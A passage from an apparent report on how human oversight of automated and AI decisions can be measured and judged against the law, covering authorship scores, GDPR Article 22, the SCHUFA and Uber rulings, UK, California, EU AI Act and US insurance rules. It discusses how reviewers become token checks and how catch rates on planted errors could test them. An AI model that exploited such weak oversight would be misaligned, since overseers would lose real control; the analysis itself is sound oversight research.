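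The measure is easy to inflate. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) added eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to a request that otherwise contained only a title, and told the model to copy them into the article. The average score rose from 55% to 75%, higher than for requests that supplied the article's key ideas. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain with it. Because the score weights each part of a text by its surprisal, a few codes can count for more than several paragraphs of argument.

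The result also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator sees. With one model, the same articles were rated 85% human on average when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when the codes were missing from it. A company that logs the full prompt and a teacher who sees only part of it could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compares a document with a baseline that a model writes from the task description alone. The baseline serves much the same purpose as the hidden half of the cases in the bail trial. Software extracts the document's content, for example as a list of claims. It then removes claims step by step, has a model rebuild the document from the rest, and stops when the rebuilt version is no more surprising than the baseline. If 5 of 20 claims are left at that point, the score is 75%. A reviewer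 who finds four specific flaws in a paper and lets an AI write them up could therefore score well, although the AI wrote nearly every sentence. Because the method scores rebuilt versions, the writer's style matters much less, and paraphrasing or translating a document changes its score little. But an invented claim can be just as surprising as an original insight, so the method would probably reward some errors too.

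Analysis of the finished text and the recorded prompt cannot establish who wrote the prompt, because the record looks the same whether a person worked out the ideas in the prompt herself or pasted them from another AI. Amin and colleagues prove that any method limited to this record must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. For example, if the true figure is either 80% or 0%, the safest guess is 40%, which is 40 points off either way. They recommend using evidence about the writing process instead, such as revision histories and authenticated logs of the person's exchanges with the AI.

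## Checking the result against a legal requirement of human involvement

Most laws on human involvement use words such as "meaningful" and leave regulators and courts to interpret them, so a catch rate of 60% or an operator's share of 83% has no fixed legal meaning. An investigator has to work out which measurements would count as evidence under each law, and what the legal consequences are if the operator turns out not to decide.

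### Article 22 of the GDPR

Legal limits on automated decisions date back to at least 1978, when a French law barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, is broader. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example of a similar effect.

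An organisation may still automate such a decision completely if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, so adding a signature is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, she should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

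The more sensible reading of "actual influence on the result" is that the operator must be able and ready to change the result. Read literally, the phrase sounds like operator influence, and a careful clerk who works out every file and always arrives at the recommendation would fail the requirement, even though she has the authority and competence and considers the data. Catching planted errors would therefore be better evidence that she meets it than a count of her overrides.

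Article 22 applies to each decision separately. In the larger benefits office, software decides 540 of the 600 daily applications without human involvement. Those 540 decisions are solely automated no matter how carefully the clerk handles the other 60, so the office needs one of the article's exceptions, most likely a law that authorises such decisions.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also clarifies that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

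### When a credit score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it lacks the information SCHUFA has about how the score was calculated.

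"Draws strongly" concerns the AI's influence on the decision, whereas the guidelines on token involvement concern the operator's influence. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That is an acceptance rate, and it leaves out how often the banks would have refused the same applicants without the score. Loan officers who refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores draw on the score very little if they would refuse 93 of them without seeing it. The Court set no figure and did not require such a comparison, so a high acceptance rate for low scores may be enough in practice to show that a decision draws strongly on the score.

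Under the judgment, whether Article 22 covers a credit agency's scores also depends on how its customers use them, so the agency needs its customers' decision logs to find out.

A later judgment from 27 February 2025 may help applicants obtain evidence. Rijo reports that it requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and to submit any trade secrecy claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

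### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at reviewers in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one of them, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team had then made the final decision. Uber also said that its internal protocols required the team to look at other facts as well as the software's output.

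The reviewers formally had both the authority and the evidence, and the lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the appeal court found that the review, carried out in Kraków, was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first block and then decided on the basis of that conversation.

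The court therefore treated three of the four closures as solely automated. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

An interview is fairly weak evidence, since the interviewer may have made up her mind beforehand, and reviewers can also study trip records closely without talking to anyone. Uber maintained that the process included meaningful human review, but the outcome depended on what it could substantiate. A log showing that the reviewers had cleared, say, 15% of the drivers flagged by the software, with reasons, would have been much stronger evidence than the protocols.

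According to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case, the court applied the same standard, that oversight must not be a token act. The court ordered Ola to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions.

Uber kept relying on its reviewers. In October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 for not giving two drivers the explanation the appeal court had required. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the company had supplied only more information about the human review.

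In a larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, on 21 August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed. In a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, it said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

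A driver loses income as soon as a block begins, so a temporary block is a separate decision, and human review before a permanent block does not cover it. Time stamps would show whether a person acted before the temporary block took effect.

Some decisions are too numerous for a company to plausibly have a person review each one. In the collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published on Rechtspraak.nl, a foundation argues that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation also breach Article 22. Since Uber could not add a reviewer for every ride, the dispute will probably depend on whether an exception applies.

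### Two tests in one British Act

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but ministers can declare by regulation that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

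The Act also changes what happens when an operator fails the test. An EU organisation may then be making an unlawful decision, whereas a British one can usually go ahead if it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a "right of challenge with safeguards".

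The same section of the Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The clerk who signs everything unread has that opportunity, so she would pass this test but should fail the general one. The two tests differ in almost exactly the way that formal authority differs from effective decision authority.

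The UK's data protection regulator set out what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
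- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The operator should check every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked ones without human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the operator was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the decision.

This would matter for a screening programme like Córdoba's, where software cleared most mammograms without anyone reading them. Under the draft guidance, the people who chose the cut-off were not involved in the decision on any particular woman's exam, because they only designed the process. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives a hospital that sorts patients by predicted risk without meaningful human involvement as an example of automated decision-making. A British clinic that copied the Córdoba workflow would probably have to meet the stricter conditions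 for health data.

The guidance is not final, and the ICO still listed it as forthcoming in a report of 13 November 2026. In May, the ICO noted "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" in a draft assessment of the guidance's impact.

### California's rules and the EU's AI Act

California's rules on automated decision-making technology received final approval on 23 September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

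An investigator can check all three conditions, but a reviewer could meet them and still never change anything. The rules also give businesses a reason to describe their staff as reviewers, since businesses without a reviewer must notify people in advance and in many cases let them opt out.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

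These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers can do, so a working override button is relevant evidence even if nobody presses it. The article requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no numerical threshold for this. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An investigator can count the verifiers and check in the log whether the second saw the first one's answer.

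### Insurance denials in the United States

American rules on health insurance are more specific about who must decide. Since January 2024, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan can deny care as medically unnecessary. The plan must also consider the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare explained that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending it.

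Several states have added their own rules, though these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans:

| State | In force since | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | 1 January 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide after considering the patient's individual circumstances. |
| **Texas** | 1 September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly. |
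| **Arizona** | 1 July 2026 | A medical director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. |

A rule that specifies only who must decide is easy to check and satisfy. A licensed doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna, satisfies it. The duty to consider the patient's history is more demanding, and access logs can show whether the doctor opened the records. None of these rules mentions performance targets such as naviHealth's, which can shape a decision before it reaches the doctor.

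The Texas rule is the hardest to apply. Suppose reviewers deny 30% of requests when they see a recommendation to deny and 20% of similar requests when the recommendation is hidden. A third of the denials in the first case depend on the recommendation. An insurer could argue that a person made every denial, while a patient could argue that the system partly made them. A court could learn the size of this effect only from a comparison of decisions made with and without the recommendation visible.

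### Matching the tests to the measurements

Most of these rules come down to the same few conditions, which correspond to measurements an investigator can make:

| Condition | Where the rules name it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority to change the decision** | EU guidelines, UK draft guidance, California, AI Act | Overrides that took effect, and targets or penalties that discourage them |
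| **Competence** | EU guidelines, UK draft guidance, California, AI Act, Medicare | Qualifications, training and the catch rate on planted errors |
| **Access to the evidence** | EU guidelines, UK draft guidance, California, US insurance rules | Which documents the operator could open and did open |
| **Time** | The UK draft guidance and Medicare require review before the decision takes effect; none sets a minimum length | Time stamps and the reading-time floor |
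| **Record of actual changes** | The UK draft guidance calls for a record of involvement; none requires a minimum number of changes | A log of the suggestion, the operator's own first answer and the final decision |

The human involvement must meet every condition, so a good result on one does not make up for failing another. For example, a well-trained clerk is not meaningfully involved if they lack the power to override the AI, or if they have that power but never open the file.

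None of the rules requires the operator to improve the outcome, so the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm would satisfy all of them if they had examined their cases.

### Does measuring answer Green's criticism?

Ben Green objects to the whole approach of requiring human involvement. The 41 policies he surveyed restrict solely automated decisions, stress that officials keep their discretion, or require meaningful human input. Green argues that such policies fail to help, because people rarely supervise algorithms well, and that they do harm. They legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person.

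Several of the laws above fit this description. In California, adding a qualified reviewer can take a tool outside the rules even if she stops none of its errors. Article 22 creates the same incentive to add a reviewer, and the Amsterdam court had to examine Uber's reviewers to find that they did not justify the exemption.

One reply is that oversight fails in this way only while nobody measures it. Airport security already measures it, and EU rules require many screeners who miss too many fake weapons to retrain. A regulator could require the benefits office's clerks to stop at least half of planted errors, at 95% confidence, while rejecting no more than 5% of correct recommendations. A team that caught 60 of 100 planted errors would just meet the first requirement, because the confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. The testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Claude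 Code would fall far short of that. A minimum override rate would be a poor substitute, because clerks could meet it by rejecting correct files.

The reply works best where someone can establish the right answer. Airports know which bags contain a fake gun, and a second expert can usually work out what benefit someone is owed, but nobody can establish the right answer for an individual bail decision. Whoever sets the test must also be independent of the employer, who could otherwise plant errors too obvious to miss.

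Even a good catch rate wouldn't show that an agency should use the tool. Clerks might reliably stop the software's miscalculations while it applied a rule that treats some applicants unfairly. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then be able to review and reject the plan. Measurement can provide the evidence about oversight, but the agency has to justify the tool separately, and can't do so by having someone sign off at the end of the process.
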